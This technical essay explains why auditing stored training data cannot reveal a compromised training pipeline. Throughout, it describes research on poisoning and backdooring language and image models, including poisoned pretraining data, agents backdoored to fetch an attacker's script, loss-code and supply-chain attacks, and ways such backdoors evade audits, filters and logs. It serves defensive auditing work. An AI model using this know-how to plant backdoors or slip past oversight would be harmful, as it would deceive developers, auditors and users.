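# Why dataset auditing cannot detect a compromised training pipeline, and what to audit instead

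## What a dataset audit checks and where it sits in training

A dataset audit examines the stored data from which a machine-learning model learns. The auditor checks where the data came from, whether its labels are right, and what share of it an attacker may have altered or planted. Developers and their customers care about this because a model learns its behavior from the training data, so anyone who can change the data has some influence over the model.

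A model also depends on its training pipeline, which is the code, libraries, settings, random numbers, hardware and compilers that turn stored data into a finished model. An auditor can pass a dataset without examining any part of the pipeline. How much that matters depends on what happens to the data between the disk and the model.

### One example on its way through training

A spam filter's dataset, for example, is a file of emails, each labeled "spam" or "legitimate". One record holds the text "Your invoice for March is attached" and the label "legitimate".

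Training begins when code called the loader reads that record from disk. The code then transforms the text by putting it into lower case, cutting it off at a maximum length and splitting it into tokens, the words and word fragments that a model handles as numbers. (With images, the code might crop or flip the picture instead.) Next, the code groups the email with, say, 31 others into a batch, the small set of examples used for one update of the model. The model computes the probability that each email in the batch is spam. If that probability is 60% for the invoice, the correct label, "not spam", has a probability of only 40%.

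The loss turns that mistake into a number, which training tries to reduce. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, averaged over the batch:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid T(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the stored email, $T$ the transformation, $y_i$ the label, $B$ the number of emails in the batch, and $\theta$ the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model). The invoice contributes $-\ln 0.4$, or about 0.92. If the model had given the correct label a probability of 95%, the invoice would have contributed about 0.05.

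Next the code computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. It then moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$, where $\eta$ sets the step size, and repeats the loop with the next batch. The training code is the part of the pipeline that loads data, computes the loss and updates the model.

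Large language models go through the same loop, starting with pretraining, a long stage on text from the web. In this stage, though, the labels come from the text itself, because the right answer at each position is the next token. Developers then fine-tune the model on much smaller sets of prompts and good responses.

### Backdoors, triggers and the poison rate

Suppose an attacker adds 200 junk emails to the spam filter's file, each containing the odd phrase "blue heron ledger" and labeled "legitimate". The training code processes them like any other emails, and the model learns that the phrase indicates legitimate mail. The filter works as well as before on ordinary mail, so its test scores look normal, but junk mail containing the phrase now gets through.

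A backdoor is hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature. That feature, here the phrase, is called the trigger. Data poisoning is planting or altering training data to cause such effects, and the poison rate is the share of training examples the attacker added or altered. If 200 of the file's million emails are planted, the poison rate is 0.02%.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, describes a case with higher stakes than junk mail, an AI system that watches a network for intruders. An attacker who poisoned the system's training data could later evade it by putting the trigger into their own traffic. The backdoor would stay inactive during normal testing.

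### The three parts of an audit

Provenance is the history of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it since. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, describes how to document it. The owner of a dataset computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Whoever revises the data signs the revision. A signed ledger that people can add to but not delete from holds the history, and outside suppliers certify that their data contains no known compromised material. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors that treats poisoned data as the main threat, also want a source address and date for every web page, and the name of the model that wrote each piece of synthetic text.

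This evidence is good at exposing tampering after collection. If someone swaps a file or edits a record, the hash no longer matches. It is much less useful for detecting text that was already bad when it arrived, because a hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since somebody hashed it.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured one such route, the comments that strangers leave on other people's websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that most language model developers draw on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. When they replaced those comments with planted text in a simulation, 71.9% of it survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying these three figures gives a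 0.13% chance that a planted comment on a random page ends up in a training corpus. The true chance is probably lower, since the calculation counts every page with comments as open to the attacker, and some sites require a login or moderate what people post. Still, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the corpus they used for comparison. A provenance record for such a page would correctly show that it came from a respectable site, but not that a stranger wrote part of it.

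To check the labels, the auditor has people or another model relabel a sample and counts the disagreements. This catches label flipping, which an open textbook from eCampusOntario lists among the basic methods of poisoning. It would probably expose the spam example if the sample included some of the 200 emails. It does not catch clean-label poisoning, which InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning* covers, because its labels are all correct and the harmful pattern is in the content. The check hardly applies to pretraining text, which has no separate labels to compare.

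The remaining part of the audit estimates the poison rate. Auditors filter the data by counting words that appear too often, running statistical tests for examples unlike the rest, or having a language model judge whether each example looks malicious. This produces a list of suspect examples and an estimate of how common they are. Filters work best on poison with a conspicuous feature, such as the same rare string in many documents. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing the filter by planting known-malicious examples and checking whether it removes them. This test is worth asking for because an estimated poison rate of zero means little if nobody knows what share of real poison the filter would have found.

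### How little poison is enough

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would have made large models safer than small ones, since the attacker would need more text to reach the same percentage of a larger corpus.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. Each document began with normal text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. This simple backdoor was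 meant to make the model produce gibberish when it encountered the trigger.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher for text that is hard to predict, such as gibberish. They compared the models' output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples still determined whether the attack worked when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

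Spot checks are unlikely to catch poisoning at a rate that low. If a share $p$ of the documents is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of $n$ documents contains none of them is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, $n$ has to be about $3/p$. At 0.00016%, assuming clean documents are about as long as poisoned ones, an auditor would have to read about 1.9 million documents and be able to recognize a poisoned one.

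The figure of 250 may not hold in every setting. The study's backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is an easy behavior to teach. The study did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product, and in a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in the work, said in its summary that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviors.

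Pretraining backdoors can survive clean fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of models, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The planted behavior was to fetch and run an attacker's script. At a poison rate of 0.1%, and with 32 tries at each prompt, their 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string inserted into the task. The agent never produced the command on a standard set of clean prompts, and its scores on capability tests matched those of an unpoisoned model. When the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. That was still ten times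 as many documents as in the gibberish experiment, which planted a simpler behavior.

### What a filter would have to achieve

If 250 documents can be enough to poison a model, a filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents an attacker supplies. Banerjee and Aarne assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, about 287,000 tokens in total, are sufficient when there is no filter. If a filter catches a share $r$ of the poison, an attacker who needs $k$ tokens to get through must supply $k/(1-r)$. Against a filter that catches 99.9%, the attacker must therefore supply about 287 million tokens. Their hypothetical model has 5 trillion parameters and 20 training tokens for each, so those 287 million tokens would be 0.00029% of a corpus of 100 trillion. Against a filter that catches 99%, the attacker would need only 29 million tokens, or 0.000029% of the corpus.

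The starting figure is somewhat low, though correcting it doesn't change the argument. Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, so the attacker needs 420,000 tokens without a filter and 420 million with the better filter, which is 0.00042% of the corpus. The extrapolation from 13 billion parameters to 5 trillion is more questionable, because 5 trillion is nearly 400 times the size of the largest model trained in the study.

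Filters are still useful. A thousandfold increase turns 250 documents into 250,000. For an attacker who works through website comments, at the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated, it turns roughly 190,000 pages into 190 million. That is a serious obstacle for an outsider, but a smaller one for someone who can write to the dataset directly.

Banerjee and Aarne point out that the calculation also favors the filter by assuming it never removes clean text by mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of clean text. On a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, it would flag a trillion clean tokens along with the 287 million poisoned ones, a ratio of about 3,500 to one. A person checking the flagged text by hand would almost never find poison, and the developer would lose a lot of good data.

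The 99.9% figure depends on what the attacker writes as well as on the filter. Hu and colleagues got their strongest results from poison written in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix, which contains very little that a filter built to spot strange strings would flag.

### Poison that passes an informed judge

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested dataset auditing under conditions close to the best case for the auditor. They built poisoned fine-tuning datasets, based on a standard set of 52,000 prompts, that gave a model a hidden bias toward a chosen target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom). They then had a language model remove every suspicious example, after giving it a full description of the attack, including the target, which is more than a real auditor would know.

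The judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the target, which is about as often as such screens flag clean data by mistake. Filtering also had little effect on the trained model. After training on the Catholicism data, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was asked to name its favorite thing of the relevant kind. It named Catholicism 66% of the time when the judge had filtered the data and 64% when the researchers had only deleted a random tenth of it. Models trained on clean data almost never gave the target. Having another model rewrite every response lowered the figure only to 44%. Screening did work on a conventional backdoor dataset with a conspicuous trigger word, where a word count and a less informed version of the judge each caught 100% of the poisoned examples.

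However, the attacker must control a large share of the dataset. The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and a version with a trigger was half poison. Unlike in Souly and colleagues' findings, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not the number. 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. An attacker can't reach that share by leaving comments on websites and would need a data supplier or an insider. Provenance records are most useful in this case because they can show who produced the responses even when the responses look harmless. The examples looked benign to the researchers, but they did not test human reviewers systematically.

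### The assumption that every dataset audit shares

Provenance, labels and poison rate are all properties of the stored file. The training loss, however, is computed from $T(x_i)$, the email after loading and transformation, and whatever label the code holds in memory at that moment.

The agencies ask data owners to store a resized, cropped or flipped item as a new entry and record the change when the alteration is "non-temporary". That rule does not cover alterations that the code makes in memory and discards after one batch, which leave the auditor nothing to hash. Banerjee and Aarne propose logging all transformations and, more ambitiously, saving some or all of the batch, loss, gradients, weights and random seeds at every training step, though they expect storage to be a major problem. Someone can also compromise training without altering the data, by changing the code that computes the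 loss.

An auditor who concludes from a clean file that the model learned from clean data therefore assumes that the code trains on the audited data and nothing else. Inspecting the file cannot establish that assumption.

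## Why a clean dataset gives no evidence about the training code

The stored dataset can be identical whether or not the training code is compromised. Some notation makes this argument exact and shows where it stops holding.

### The argument in symbols

A finished model $M$ is the output of a function with four inputs:

$$M = f(D, C, E, r)$$

$D$ is the stored dataset and $C$ is the training code. $E$ is the environment the code runs in, including libraries, compilers, drivers and hardware. The random numbers $r$ set the model's starting parameters and the order in which the code reads the data.

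Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) use a similar breakdown in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, which studies how a developer could prove to an outsider which data a model learned from. Reproducing a training run requires the data in order, the type of model, the loss function, the update rule, the random seeds and possibly details of the software and hardware. Even then, small differences in how hardware does arithmetic prevent two runs from ending with exactly the same parameters. They therefore ask the developer to hand over the training code and a series of saved checkpoints along with the data.

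A dataset audit has only one input:

$$a = A(D)$$

Here $D$ includes the labels and the provenance records, and $a$ is either "pass" or "fail". The auditor may draw random samples or use a language model as a judge, but the result does not depend on $C$, $E$ or $r$.

Now compare honest code $C_0$ with malicious code $C_1$, where both run on the same dataset and leave it unchanged. The auditor examines the same file in both cases, so a pass is equally likely:

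$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid C_1)}{P(\text{pass} \mid C_0)} = 1$$

This fraction is a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors one explanation over another. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 1, so someone who put the odds of malicious against honest code at 1 to 95 before the audit should keep the same odds afterwards. A more thorough audit wouldn't help, because reading every record of $D$ instead of a sample still doesn't make $C$ an input to the audit.

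The argument depends on the attacker leaving no trace in the data, and some attackers will be careless. For example, an insider who changes the code might also plant a few records in the dataset. If a share $q$ of code-level attackers leave traces in the data that the auditor would find, the likelihood ratio falls to $1 - q$. With $q$ at 10%, the ratio is 0.9, so a pass is weak evidence that the code has not been compromised. But $q$ is probably small, since an attacker who controls the code gains little by also changing the data.

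The same reasoning applies to $E$ and $r$. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in certain simple models by running the honest algorithm on the given data and tampering only with the random numbers, $r$. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from a clean one, even if the auditor has the training data and a complete description of the model. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems used in cryptography, and it covers models with a single layer of random features, which are much simpler than modern language models. Within those limits, an auditor could check the data and the training code, find nothing wrong, and still have a backdoored model.

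### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a customer believes there is a 95% chance that a model's data and code are both clean, a 4% chance that the data is poisoned, and a 1% chance that the data is clean but someone has compromised the code. Like Banerjee and Aarne, this customer considers poisoned data the likelier problem. Suppose also that the audit fails every poisoned dataset and passes every clean one, which is a generous assumption given how much poison real filters miss.

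| Situation | Chance before the audit | Chance of passing | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, honest code | 95% | 100% | 95/96, or 98.96% |
| Poisoned data | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean data, compromised code | 1% | 100% | 1/96, or 1.04% |

The audit is useful because it lowers the total chance of a compromise from 5% to 1.04%. But the chance of compromised code rises slightly, from 1% to 1.04%, because the audit rules out the 4% chance of a compromised dataset and the probabilities of the two remaining possibilities must add up to 100%. The odds of compromised code against no compromise are still 1 to 95.

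A less accurate audit gives nearly the same result. If the auditor catches only half of poisoned datasets, the chance of compromised code after a pass is 1/98, or 1.02%. If the audit passes every dataset, the chance stays at 1%. A perfect audit can lower it below 1% only if some attackers who compromise the code also leave traces in the data. If one in ten of them leaves a trace that the auditor finds, the chance after a pass is 0.94%. If half of them do, it is 0.52%.

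A company's decision to commission a data audit could justify starting from a figure lower than 1%, since a customer might reasonably think that such a company probably looks after its code too. The dataset passing the audit is no reason to lower the figure further.

### An attack on the loss code

Researchers have built attacks that fit this description. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020), a survey, lists code poisoning as one of six ways to plant a backdoor, separate from tampering with collected data. Gao and colleagues think it requires the least of the attacker, who needs no access to the training data or the model's design. It could also reach the most victims, because many developers build on the same few frameworks, which depend on third-party packages that are hard to audit.

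*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) describes an attack that alters only the code that computes the loss. It leaves the model's design, the settings and the code that updates the parameters unchanged. The attack is "blind" because the attacker never sees the dataset, the running code or the finished model, and knows only roughly what the model is for and what kind of data it uses.

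At each step, the altered code computed the normal loss on the batch. It then copied the inputs in memory, without writing the copies to disk, added the trigger to them and gave them the label that the attacker wanted. It computed a second loss on these copies and returned a mixture of the two losses. An optimization method chose the balance between them, since a blind attacker cannot tune it by hand. The rest of the training code then updated the model to reduce the mixture, just as it would have reduced the normal loss.

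In one experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photos sorted into 1,000 categories. The backdoor was meant to make the model label any photo containing a certain nine-pixel pattern "hen". Models trained from scratch with and without the backdoor both classified 65.3% of ordinary test photos correctly, but the backdoor's success rate on photos with the pattern rose from 0% to 99%. The altered code began making poisoned copies only after the loss had fallen below a set level.

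In the other experiment most relevant to an auditor, a model classified film reviews as positive or negative, with 10,000 reviews for training and 5,000 for testing. The trigger was the name of Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 91.4% to 91.3%, while the share of reviews with the name that the model labeled positive rose from 53% to 98%. The starting figure is high because many reviews are positive anyway. Nobody has to insert the trigger when the model is in use, because it works on any review that mentions Wood. Even an auditor who knew the name and searched the training file for it would have found only real reviews with their original labels.

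The altered code can also teach the model a task unrelated to the stored labels. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to count the faces in a photo, using labels that gave only the number of people. When a particular pixel was switched off, the backdoored model instead identified which of four chosen individuals was in the picture. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 4% for a model without the backdoor, while its counting accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.9%. The attacker's code needs a way to tell who is in each training photo, and the researchers suggest that it could read the photo's metadata or run its own classifier. A check of this dataset's labels would have found the counts correct.

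These models were small, and the language model had only 82 million parameters. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack on the fine-tuning of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In its scenario, a company downloads an open model along with the code that defines its structure, and fine-tunes it on private data. The company controls the data, the preprocessing and the training scripts, while the attacker controls only the downloaded model code. That code makes the model memorize secrets in the data, such as passwords and access keys, which the attacker later extracts by querying the model.

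The researchers tested this by planting synthetic secrets in public datasets. On three tasks with the 3-billion-parameter model, the attack reproduced at least 98% of the secrets character for character. The model's scores on its real task were at most 2.9% lower than after clean fine-tuning, and the loss in the training logs closely followed that of a clean run. An auditor who removed the secrets from the data would have left the attacker less to steal, but would not have detected the attack.

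### The hidden poison rate

Making poisoned copies for every batch takes time and memory, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested a reduced version on the film reviews. It altered only 10% of the batches, and in each of those it replaced half of the reviews with poisoned ones. The share of poisoned examples that the model learned from was therefore

$$0.10 \times 0.50 = 0.05$$

or 5%. On 10,000 reviews, that comes to about 500 in each pass through the data. The batches held 32 reviews each, so a pass had about 313 batches, of which about 31 contained 16 poisoned reviews apiece. The poison rate in the stored file was zero.

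If the 500 poisoned reviews had been stored on disk, an auditor could easily have detected them. A random sample of 60 reviews would have a 95% chance of including at least one, and many of the poisoned ones would have been plainly negative reviews labeled positive. The attacker can poison so many examples, and so obviously, because no auditor will read them.

The reduced attack was also hard to spot from the results. Accuracy on ordinary reviews ranged from 90.4% to 91.2% with the attack and from 90.7% to 91.4% without it. The code replaced reviews instead of adding them, so the number of training examples did not change either.

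### Why noisy training did not stop the attack

Some defenses try to stop a model from learning a backdoor even when an auditor has missed some poison. One of them, differentially private training, was designed to protect privacy by limiting how much a model can learn from any one example. The code computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example in a batch of $B$, shortens ("clips") any gradient longer than a limit $S$, takes the average and adds random noise:

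$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathrm{clip}(g_i, S) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

If 1% of the examples are poisoned, their combined contribution to the average has a length of at most 1% of $S$. The clean examples outweigh it, and the noise helps mask what remains.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared two attacks on an ImageNet model under this defense, with $S$ set to 10 and $\sigma$ to 0.05. These settings suppressed ordinary data poisoning of 1% of the training set while keeping the model's accuracy at 66%. The defense did not stop the code attack, whose backdoor still worked 99% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary photos was the same as without the attack.

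The defense assumes that poisoned examples are rare, which is reasonable when an attacker has to get each one past an auditor. But the full version of the code attack adds the backdoor loss to every batch, so every gradient includes a backdoor component. Clipping shrinks that component along with the rest of the gradient, and averaging can't dilute it with clean gradients because there are none. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that their reduced version, which leaves 90% of batches unchanged, would be more vulnerable to this defense.

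Noisy training can work against altered code. When Li and colleagues tried a much stronger privacy setting against their attack on language models, the attack's success rate dropped to zero. But the noise also wiped out more than half of the improvement on tasks where the model depended on fine-tuning to learn new skills. The researchers add that malicious code running in the same program could detect the defense and switch it off.

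A clean audit can also make a developer less likely to use a defense like this. Most backdoor defenses are meant for people who distrust their data or the party that trained their model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that someone who trains their own model on trusted data has no obvious reason to run these defenses.

### Hashing the data and logging the batches

Besides having the dataset audited, most developers can hash it before and after training and compare both hashes with the one the auditor recorded. This is worth doing because it rules out someone swapping the file between the audit and the training run. But matching hashes don't show that the training code read that file, or that it trained the model on nothing else. All three hashes would have matched even in the film-review experiment.

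Hashes and audits are more useful when the pipeline writes intermediate results to disk. Many developers convert their text to tokens once and store the result, to avoid repeating the work on every run. If a careless attacker's code alters examples before that point, the stored copy will contain the poison, and an auditor may find it there but not in the original file. An audit may also find the poison when an attacker compromises the system that gathers the data, because the poison then ends up in the dataset itself. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested this kind of attack with recorded sessions of AI agents at work.

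A log of batches gives an auditor more information than a hash. If the loader records each batch it outputs, an auditor can check that the examples match the audited file and that the labels haven't changed. The log would expose a loader that swaps in other data or a transformation that stamps a trigger on images, as long as the recording happens after those steps. It also records the order of the batches, which attackers can exploit and which a hash of the file doesn't capture.

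But the blind attack begins after the loader finishes. The log from the film-review run would list 10,000 genuine reviews with correct labels, including the 500 or so that the loss code then replaced.

The developer could instead log examples as they enter the model. An auditor who compared this log with the original would find about 500 reviews that differed, which would be strong evidence of tampering. This comparison would miss the attack by Li and colleagues, because malicious code inside the model creates the extra training examples there and both logs would look clean. Detecting that attack requires examining the computation itself, for instance by comparing the chain of operations behind each loss with a signed reference copy, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose.

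Both attacks use extra computing resources. The attack by Li and colleagues made training 13.8% slower and used 0.55% more memory. The full version of the blind attack runs the model an extra time on each batch and computes additional gradients, which also takes time and memory. A developer who has run the same job many times on the same machines might notice the difference. But training time also varies with the hardware, the batch size and other settings, so the developer needs a stable baseline, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that many popular frameworks don't have one. A dataset audit doesn't include training times.

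### Searching for influential examples

An auditor could also work back from the model's behavior to the data. Training data attribution methods score each stored example by how much it contributed to a particular prediction. When the model misbehaves on an input, the auditor reads the highest-scoring examples first.

This can work very well when the poison is in the file. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) reports a test on a standard set of 50,000 small images, 1% of them poisoned, with 50 poisoned images in each of ten classes. For each test image with a trigger, several methods picked the 50 training images that mattered most, and each method was scored on how many of the 50 relevant poisoned images it found. The best method found essentially all of them, and a simple comparison of the model's representations of the images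 found 98.5%. Two established techniques did very badly. TRAK found 0.9% and an influence-function method found 5.8%, while picking at random would have found 1.1%. As with a filter, an auditor can conclude little from a search that finds nothing until they have tried the method on planted poison.

Even the best method only ranks stored examples. If the poison existed only in memory, the method would still return its top 50. In the film-review case, those might be honest reviews that mention Ed Wood or are very positive. The auditor could then blame harmless examples, or whoever supplied them.

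An auditor can get evidence about the code from such a search by deleting the highest-ranked examples, retraining the model with the same code and testing it again. If the backdoor came from those examples, it should weaken or disappear. If it comes back at full strength however many top-ranked examples the auditor deletes, the cause is probably somewhere else in the pipeline. This goes beyond a dataset audit, because it involves running the training code and testing the resulting model. It also requires an input that sets off the backdoor, which an auditor asked only to check the data is unlikely to have.

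### Audit tools inside the compromised system

Hashes and logs can't be assumed accurate if the tools that produce them run on the same system as the malicious code. A program that hashes a file depends on libraries to open the file, read it and do the arithmetic. Malicious code in the same process can replace any of these libraries. It can give the hashing function a clean copy of the data while the training code reads a different one, or return the expected hash. Loggers have the same weakness, since malicious code can record the batch that the auditor expects to see instead of the real one.

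The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which audit tool the developer will use. In October 2026, someone slipped malicious files into a release of LiteLLM, a Python package for working with language models, and those files ran every time Python started (Singh, 2026, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*). The files stole credentials and opened a backdoor, and nothing suggests that they altered anyone's training. But an audit script written in Python would have started on an affected machine with the attacker's code already running.

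An auditor can get reliable evidence about the stored data by copying the dataset to a separate machine, whose software came from a source the attacker could not have reached, and hashing it there. The hash still gives no evidence about the training code, because the same hash is equally likely whether or not that code was compromised.

Comparing a suspect model with a second model trained on data known to be clean also won't reveal a backdoor if the same compromised code trains both, because the code will plant the backdoor in both, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warn. The second model is a useful reference only if the auditor trains it with independently obtained code, on a system that doesn't share the suspect libraries.

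## Mapping the other places where a pipeline can change the model

The loss code is one of many places where someone can change what a model learns without touching the stored data. To find the others, an auditor needs a list of every step between the dataset and the running model. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), a paper about malicious compilers, provides a good starting list of 24 insertion points, where an attacker could add a backdoor, and 24 observation points, where a defender could look for one.

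A dataset audit covers at most four of the observation points: the data as collected, the data after cleaning, and the training and test sets that developers split it into. The other 20 include the examples after preprocessing, the batches, the model's design, its starting weights (parameters), the training settings, the trained weights, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. Only three of the insertion points (the original data, the cleaning and the split) come early enough to change what a dataset auditor sees. These counts show how much of the pipeline the audit leaves out, but they don't measure risk, since the list gives the hardware as much space as the original data.

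### Drawing the map for a particular pipeline

The *ImpNet* map omits the compiler used during training, as Clifford and colleagues point out, and it has no entry for the environments and graders used in reinforcement learning. An auditor should therefore draw a new map for each pipeline.

The easiest way to map these places is to work backward from the deployed model. For each file, the auditor asks which program wrote it, what that program read, and who could have changed the program or its inputs. The auditor then repeats these questions for each input, stopping only at the stored dataset or at something from an outside supplier.

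For the spam filter, the deployed file might be a program that a compiler produced from the trained weights. The training code produced those weights, starting from a language model that another company had published and using code that came with it. The loader built the batches from the audited emails, using a text-processing library and a random number generator. The auditor therefore has at least six things to check besides the emails and the loss code: the compiler, the published model, its code, the loader, the library and the generator.

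The auditor should also note which intermediate results still exist after the run. Batches, for example, survive only if the code logs them, so developers have to decide what to record before training starts.

### Augmentation routines

Augmentation randomly changes training examples, such as by rotating or recoloring a picture, so that the model learns to cope with variation. The changes usually happen in memory, and the code often comes from an outside library.

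*Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) altered only the augmentation routine. In the simplest version, the routine sometimes applied a particular transformation, such as a 45-degree rotation, and changed the picture's label to the attacker's category. The trained model then put pictures rotated by that angle into that category. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories, the rotation worked on 100% of test pictures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 94.7%, compared with 94.4% for a clean model. An upside-down flip was easier to notice because it lowered ordinary accuracy by 2 percentage points.

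The stored photos and labels were unchanged, so the dataset would have passed an audit. A log of labels after augmentation would reveal the relabeling, unless the routine is supposed to change labels. CutMix, an established routine that pastes part of one picture into another, does change them. A backdoor disguised as CutMix worked on more than 99% of CIFAR-10 test pictures.

Rance and colleagues also built versions that leave the labels alone. One uses a small neural network to generate new pictures, and the backdoor is in that network's weights. Reading the library's code would not reveal it, so an auditor would have to look at the pictures the network produces. Another version makes only changes the routine is allowed to make, but it chooses the amounts to steer the model instead of drawing them at random. Every picture and label looks legitimate, so an auditor needs a record of the amounts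 and a way to check that they were drawn at random.

These experiments all used small image models and are now mainly of historical interest. Language model pipelines also transform examples in memory, so the same kind of access exists, but these experiments don't show how well an attacker could use it.

### Batch order

An attacker can influence a model without changing any example, because each update starts from the parameters that the previous one left behind. Suppose that training consists of two batches, whose gradients at the starting parameters $\theta$ are $g_1$ and $g_2$. After both updates, the parameters are approximately

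$$\theta - \eta(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2 g_1$$

where $H_2$ describes how the second batch's gradient changes as the parameters move. If the batches swap places, the last term becomes $\eta^2 H_1 g_2$. The main effect is the same in either order, but the small last term is different. Random shuffling keeps these small terms from consistently favoring one direction, and an attacker who controls the shuffling can remove that protection.

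Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) tested this on small models in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the update procedure described above). Reordering whole batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to about 79%, and regrouping the examples into different batches reduced it to little better than guessing. On a small news classifier, reordering whole batches did almost no harm, but regrouping lowered accuracy from 91% to as little as 57%. A developer would probably notice damage this large.

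Their backdoor is harder to notice. A batch affects the model only through its gradient, and two very different batches can have nearly the same gradient. The attacker therefore selects genuine, correctly labeled pictures whose combined gradient resembles that of a poisoned batch. This attack was much less reliable than changing the loss code. When the attacker could see the model's loss, the best version of the backdoor worked 91% of the time, with a standard deviation of 13 points across target categories. Without that access, it worked 68% of the time, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Ordinary poisoned data worked more than 99% of the time. Accuracy on pictures without the trigger stayed within about one point of a clean model's. The successful trigger was a pattern affecting 30% of the picture, and another trigger, made of white lines, never worked more than 34% of the time.

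An auditor who compared the logged batches with the audited dataset would find only genuine examples with correct labels. Counting how often each example appears would be more useful, because the backdoor relies on repeating some pictures and leaving others out. An attack that only reorders the examples would pass both checks. To catch it, the auditor has to regenerate the expected order from the random seed and compare it with the log, which works only if the developer committed to the seed before training.

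The malicious code could also be outside the training code. Shumailov and colleagues list the operating system's file handling, the disk and the storage manager among the places where it could run. An auditor who reads only the training repository would miss malicious code in any of these places.

Rance and colleagues later found that steering the augmentation settings produced a better backdoor than choosing among batches. A 2023 study showed that the order of the data can also change a model's accuracy for particular groups of people.

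### Random number generators

Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a fixed procedure that expands a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence. Anyone who knows the seed and the procedure can compute the whole sequence.

*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) traces where machine learning uses random numbers. They determine the starting weights, the order of the data, the split between training and test data, the augmentation, the noise in differentially private training, and which parts of a model dropout switches off during training. A single compromised generator can therefore affect several stages of the pipeline at once, and none of those effects appears in the stored data.

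Prabhu and colleagues review attacks that go beyond the early work on image backdoors. In one from 2024, the attacker controls which parts of the model are switched off by dropout, so that the model learns some categories badly. In another, a malicious generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library, makes a model look certifiably resistant to small changes in its input when it isn't. A search for triggers would not find either attack.

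The researchers also found weaknesses that require no break-in. Keras, a popular framework, uses a fixed piece of text as its seed by default. TensorFlow Federated, which trains models across many devices, takes the seed for its privacy noise from the server's clock. If an attacker knows the starting time to within ten seconds and the clock counts microseconds, only ten million seeds are possible, and a computer can try them all. Most of the frameworks check that the same seed gives the same numbers, but they don't test whether the numbers follow the right distribution, so a generator that is biased in the same way every time can pass.

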